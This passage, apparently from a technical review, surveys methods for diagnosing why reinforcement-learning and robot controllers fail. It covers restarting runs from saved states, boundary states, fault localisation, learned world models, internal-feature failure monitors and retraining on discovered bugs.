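Time limits also distort the result, because each continuation had only the steps left in the original run. With fewer than 100 steps left, 0.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 18–23% when 200 were left. A late failure may therefore mean only that time ran out. *FailPoint-X* reduces this problem by measuring success within 1,200 steps of every restored state.

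Random variation in the actions can also change what the controller is able to do. In one run, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and random variation sometimes shook it free. When the arm was carrying an object, random variation made it drop the object more often.

If some continuations succeed at the stage where the normal run failed, the controller can perform the manoeuvre at least occasionally, so its fault may be choosing actions badly rather than lacking the skill. Rogers and colleagues note that if all the continuations fail, the result shows what this controller can recover from, not what is physically possible. The tester can call the failure a missing skill only if a different controller succeeds from the same state.

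### Starting at the difficult moments

A tester can look for the difficult moments in a successful run instead of waiting for a controller to fail. Tappler and colleagues did this for the video game Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their program searched for a way through a level, backing up whenever the character died. It found one complete run, called the reference run, and listed the places along it where the search had taken a wrong turn. They call these places boundary states because success is still possible there, but one wrong action can make failure unavoidable.

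Each test replayed the reference run up to a boundary state and then let the controller play the next 40 steps. Each test was repeated ten times. The starting points were solvable, because the reference run finished the level from them. A controller with a large set of possible actions died in about 38% of these tests, and one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10%. The simpler controller may have had an advantage, because the search used the same two actions and so probably led to situations it had already encountered.

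The controller with the large action set failed least at the early boundary states, which it had practised most. Tappler and colleagues also started tests a few steps before and after each boundary state, and found failures at two places where starting exactly on the boundary had produced none. At one of them, a tester using only the exact boundary state would have wrongly concluded that the controller could handle the obstacle. As evidence of a missing skill, a tester would want failures throughout the range of starting points around a boundary state, and at other obstacles that require the same jump.

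### Finding the decision responsible

Steinmetz and colleagues' definition of a bug, described earlier, covers every starting state from which the controller fails but could have avoided failing. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* that this includes states long before the mistake. If a car accelerates into a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier also counts as a bug, even if it took the corner perfectly.

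They therefore define a fault as a single decision that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some controller could avoid disaster from there, whatever chance events follow. Their program checks the states of a failed run from last to first, reusing earlier results to save time. In the car's run, the fault is the last action the car took while a crash could still be ruled out.

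The most effective version of the search found at least one fault in 86% of the runs, and almost always just one. In a deterministic task, a run that starts safe and ends in a crash contains exactly one fault, because once no controller can avoid disaster, nothing later can restore safety. When chance is involved, a lucky outcome can return the system to safety, and the controller can then make another mistake.

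A controller that makes one fault per run may still need more than one correction, because it may make another mistake right after the first is corrected. Jain and colleagues also searched for safe alternatives that differed from the learned controller in at most one decision per run. Finding one is good evidence of an isolated mistake, since the controller handles everything else. For a considerable share of the bugs, no single change was enough. Some of those controllers may lack a skill, but others may need repeated changes only because the safe alternative goes round in a loop.

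Their definition of safety also ignores whether the task gets done, so a walker that stops in front of the block and stands there counts as safe. The search would therefore identify the last decision before the fall became unavoidable as the cause, even if the walker had never been able to step over anything. To locate a missing skill, the tester should ask whether any controller could still finish the task within the time limit, not just avoid falling.

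The controller may also have chosen the right action, but the system carried it out badly. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) studies runs in which the system does not perform the action the controller chose. The researchers created test data by replacing chosen actions with others in seven standard environments. If a fault in the simulated knee motor weakens every command to lift the foot, the walker will trip at the same stage from many starts and appear to lack a skill. In a deterministic simulator, the tester can compute the state each command should have produced and compare it with the recorded one. The first mismatch identifies the failed action.

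### Failures in a learned simulator

All of these tests assume that the simulator reproduces failures correctly. This assumption is a particular concern with learned world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. They can replace a conventional simulator, but Zhang and colleagues found that they often misrepresent why and where controllers fail.

The researchers ran the same controllers in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or the real world, and in up to seven world models. The reference runs were:

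| Reference environment | Tasks | Controllers per task | Runs per controller and task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated single arm | 10 | 3 | 50 | 1,500 |
| RoboTwin, simulated pair of arms | 20 | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| G1, real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 50 | 400 |

On RoboTwin, the world models' estimates of how often a controller made planning and execution errors were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Repeating the reference runs changed these rates by only about 6 points. The models were even less accurate about the stage at which a controller failed. In the block-arranging task, FastWAM mostly failed to grasp the smallest block. A world model called DreamDojo instead showed 6% of all runs failing at that grasp and 46% failing at placing, so a developer relying on it would have trained the wrong skill. DreamDojo made the same shift from grasping to placing for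 all five controllers.

A world model can rank controllers fairly well by success rate and still be wrong about the stage at which they fail. Across controllers, DW05's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference rates, but its rates of failure at each stage had a correlation of only 0.05. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, respectively.

The researchers also selected pairs of neighbouring scenes, called boundary pairs, where the same controller's success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. To find them, they changed an object's position, orientation or size in small steps and ran the controller ten times at each step. They chose 60 pairs on RoboTwin and 60 on LIBERO, then measured the success rates again with new seeds.

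Seven world models, each compared on 60 RoboTwin pairs, understated the change in success in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a controller's success from 100% to 0%. Two of the models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

The 95.2% partly reflects the size of the real changes, because a model can't overstate a drop from 100% to 0%. New runs reproduced the changes to within two points on average, which suggests that many success rates were at or near those extremes. The size of the errors is more informative. Predictions were wrong by 46 to 72 points on average, depending on the model and the type of change. Even the best model for each type identified the worse of the two scenes in only 59% to 76% of cases.

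In a learned simulator, a perturbation test tends to make a controller look less sensitive to its starting conditions than it is. Sharp switches between success and failure become gradual or disappear, and a controller that fails only in a narrow band of starting conditions may seem mediocre everywhere. The tester can still use the learned simulator to find suspicious starts with little effort, but should confirm the stage at which the controller fails, and any boundary between success and failure, in a conventional simulator or on the robot.

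### Looking inside the controller

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the controller may have misjudged where the bowl is or decided to close too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use the internal activity of the controller's network to try to distinguish these errors. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They give a feature a name such as "gripper near the bowl" only if that description is true almost every time the feature is active, including in runs not used to choose the name.

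The MIND monitor compares features such as "gripper closing next" and "gripper near the bowl" with their usual behaviour in successful runs, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. If "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not, it reports an early decision to close the gripper.

To train and evaluate the monitor, the researchers had to determine when each failure began. They found the earliest phase of the task that the failed run never reached, such as holding the bowl, and then the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached it. If the robot dropped the object, they also noted the step of the last drop. They took the earlier of these steps as the onset of the failure.

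The onset marks when the run fell behind, which can differ from the last point at which it could have been saved. Suppose the chosen share is 90%, and 90% of successful walkers have a foot over the block by step 50. A walker that trips and a walker that approaches slowly then both have their onset at step 50. In the earlier example, no rescue worked after step 44 for the walker that tripped, but the slow walker could still succeed after step 50.

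With π0.5 in simulation, MIND detected 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after onset, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. It was much less accurate at explaining failures. It identified the right category in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of π0.5's, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of task phases that their features describe.

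A feature's name describes when the feature is active, but not necessarily what it makes the controller do. When the researchers forced individual motion features to stay active in OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 features. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction.

Rogers and colleagues applied a similar method to their OpenVLA runs. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed. High activity coincided with the arm staying almost still near its target. In the three clearest failures on a task with two moka pots, the gripper reached the middle pot and touched it but never carried it to the stove. The researchers found this shared failure stage without anyone labelling stages in advance. They treat such features as markers of failure, not causes.

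Testers can use the controller's internal features to choose which stage to test next. In the moka-pot task, they could restore one state with the pot already in the gripper and another with the open gripper well positioned around the handle. If OpenVLA finishes the task from the first state but still fails from the second, it probably can't grasp the pot.

### Retraining as a test

A developer can test for a missing skill by teaching it and then checking whether the controller also succeeds from starts that require the same manoeuvre but were not in the training data. If the walker is retrained on its failing start at 2.00 m and then clears the block from there, it may only have learned a sequence of movements for that distance.

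Eniser, Lin and colleagues, in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), built such repairs into training. They applied a version of the relaxation test to 500 or 1,000 pairs of starts. Whenever the controller scored worse from the easier start in every repeated run, they added that start to the ones used for training. They tested for bugs regularly and set the chance of training from one of them to

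p∗ = α(1 − Δ)

Δ is the average change in normalised reward from one run to the next, and α was 0.5 in five of the six environments. The controller therefore trained on its bugs more when its rewards were steady.

Compared with ordinary training, training on bugs clearly reduced the number of bugs in two environments, reduced it slightly in two, and gave mixed results in the other two, including *Bipedal Walker*. The researchers suspect that the controller overfits to the bugs when there are few of them, and that in hard tasks, training on bugs makes it forget how to handle ordinary starts.

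Even the clear reductions in bug count are weak evidence that a skill was repaired. The starting conditions used to count bugs came from the same pool as those used for training, so a controller could lower its count by learning those particular conditions. Testing on a separate pool would have shown whether the improvement carried over to new ones.

Kang and colleagues tested retrained controllers on new starts. They took the *Bipedal Walker* controller from their comparison of fuzzers and retrained six copies, each on crashes found by a different method. Steps from the crashes made up a tenth of the training data but were weighted ten times as heavily as ordinary steps, so they accounted for just over half of the effective training. The researchers then repeated every search and ran each copy from 1,000 random starts kept aside for testing. The original controller had failed from 16 of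 those starts.

The last two columns below follow from the reported failure and regression rates, assuming a regression is a starting condition from which the controller succeeded before retraining and failed afterwards.

| Source of the training crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change in crashes found by random testing | Old failures fixed, out of 16 | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
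| Random testing | −8% | −8% | 10 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | 12 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | 12 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | 14 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | 14 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | 12 | 15 |

When each retrained copy was tested with the method that supplied its training crashes, the QDFuzz copy improved most, with 42% fewer crashes than the original. But random testing found 15% more crashes in it than in the original, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. Retraining on crashes from each of four other methods also reduced QDFuzz's count further, by 51% to 80%. The 42% drop is therefore poor evidence that the copy learned to handle the particular failures it was trained on.

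SeqDivFuzz supplied only 85 crashes, but retraining on them was the only repair that reduced the crash count for all six methods, by 2% to 80%. The copy retrained on these crashes still failed from 16 of the 1,000 reserved starts, the same number as the original.

The last two columns show that every copy fixed most of the old failures, whichever crashes it had practised, but also acquired about as many new ones or more. If the original controller had lacked one skill, its failures should have disappeared together when a copy learned that skill, without so many new ones appearing. This pattern looks more like a controller with scattered weak spots that move whenever training changes the network slightly.

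Some doubt remains because two comparisons are missing. A rerun of the unchanged controller would show how many outcomes change without retraining, and a copy retrained only on ordinary steps would show the effect of extra training alone. The original controller also failed so rarely that it probably had no large skill gap to repair.

A developer can get better evidence by deciding on the comparisons in advance. For the walker, this could mean retraining one copy on stepping over the block from 20 distances and another for equally long on level ground, then testing both from 40 distances that neither has practised. The results might be:

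| Controller | Successes from 40 new starts with the block | Successes from 40 starts on level ground |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 39 |
| Retrained on level ground | 4 | 40 |
| Retrained with the block | 34 | 39 |

Practice with the block evidently produced the improvement, which carried over to new starts without harming ordinary walking. But the original controller may already have been able to step over a block. It may have needed only to learn where to put its feet on the approach so that its existing swing would clear the block. Or it may have had the movement but not used it at the right moment, in which case training taught it only when to step. Sometimes no training is needed, as when Chen and colleagues raised a controller's success on LIBERO-PRO just by correcting its instructions.

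The tester can check these possibilities by starting the original controller in front of the block with its foot well placed. If it clears the block from there, it could already do the swing, and the retrained copy must have learned something else. If it still falls but the retrained copy clears the block from the same states, the swing was the weak part.

Failed retraining is no more conclusive. The walker may not improve because the training data contained too few good examples, the updates were too small, or new training overwrote what it had learned earlier. None of these means that the start is infeasible or that the controller already had the skill.
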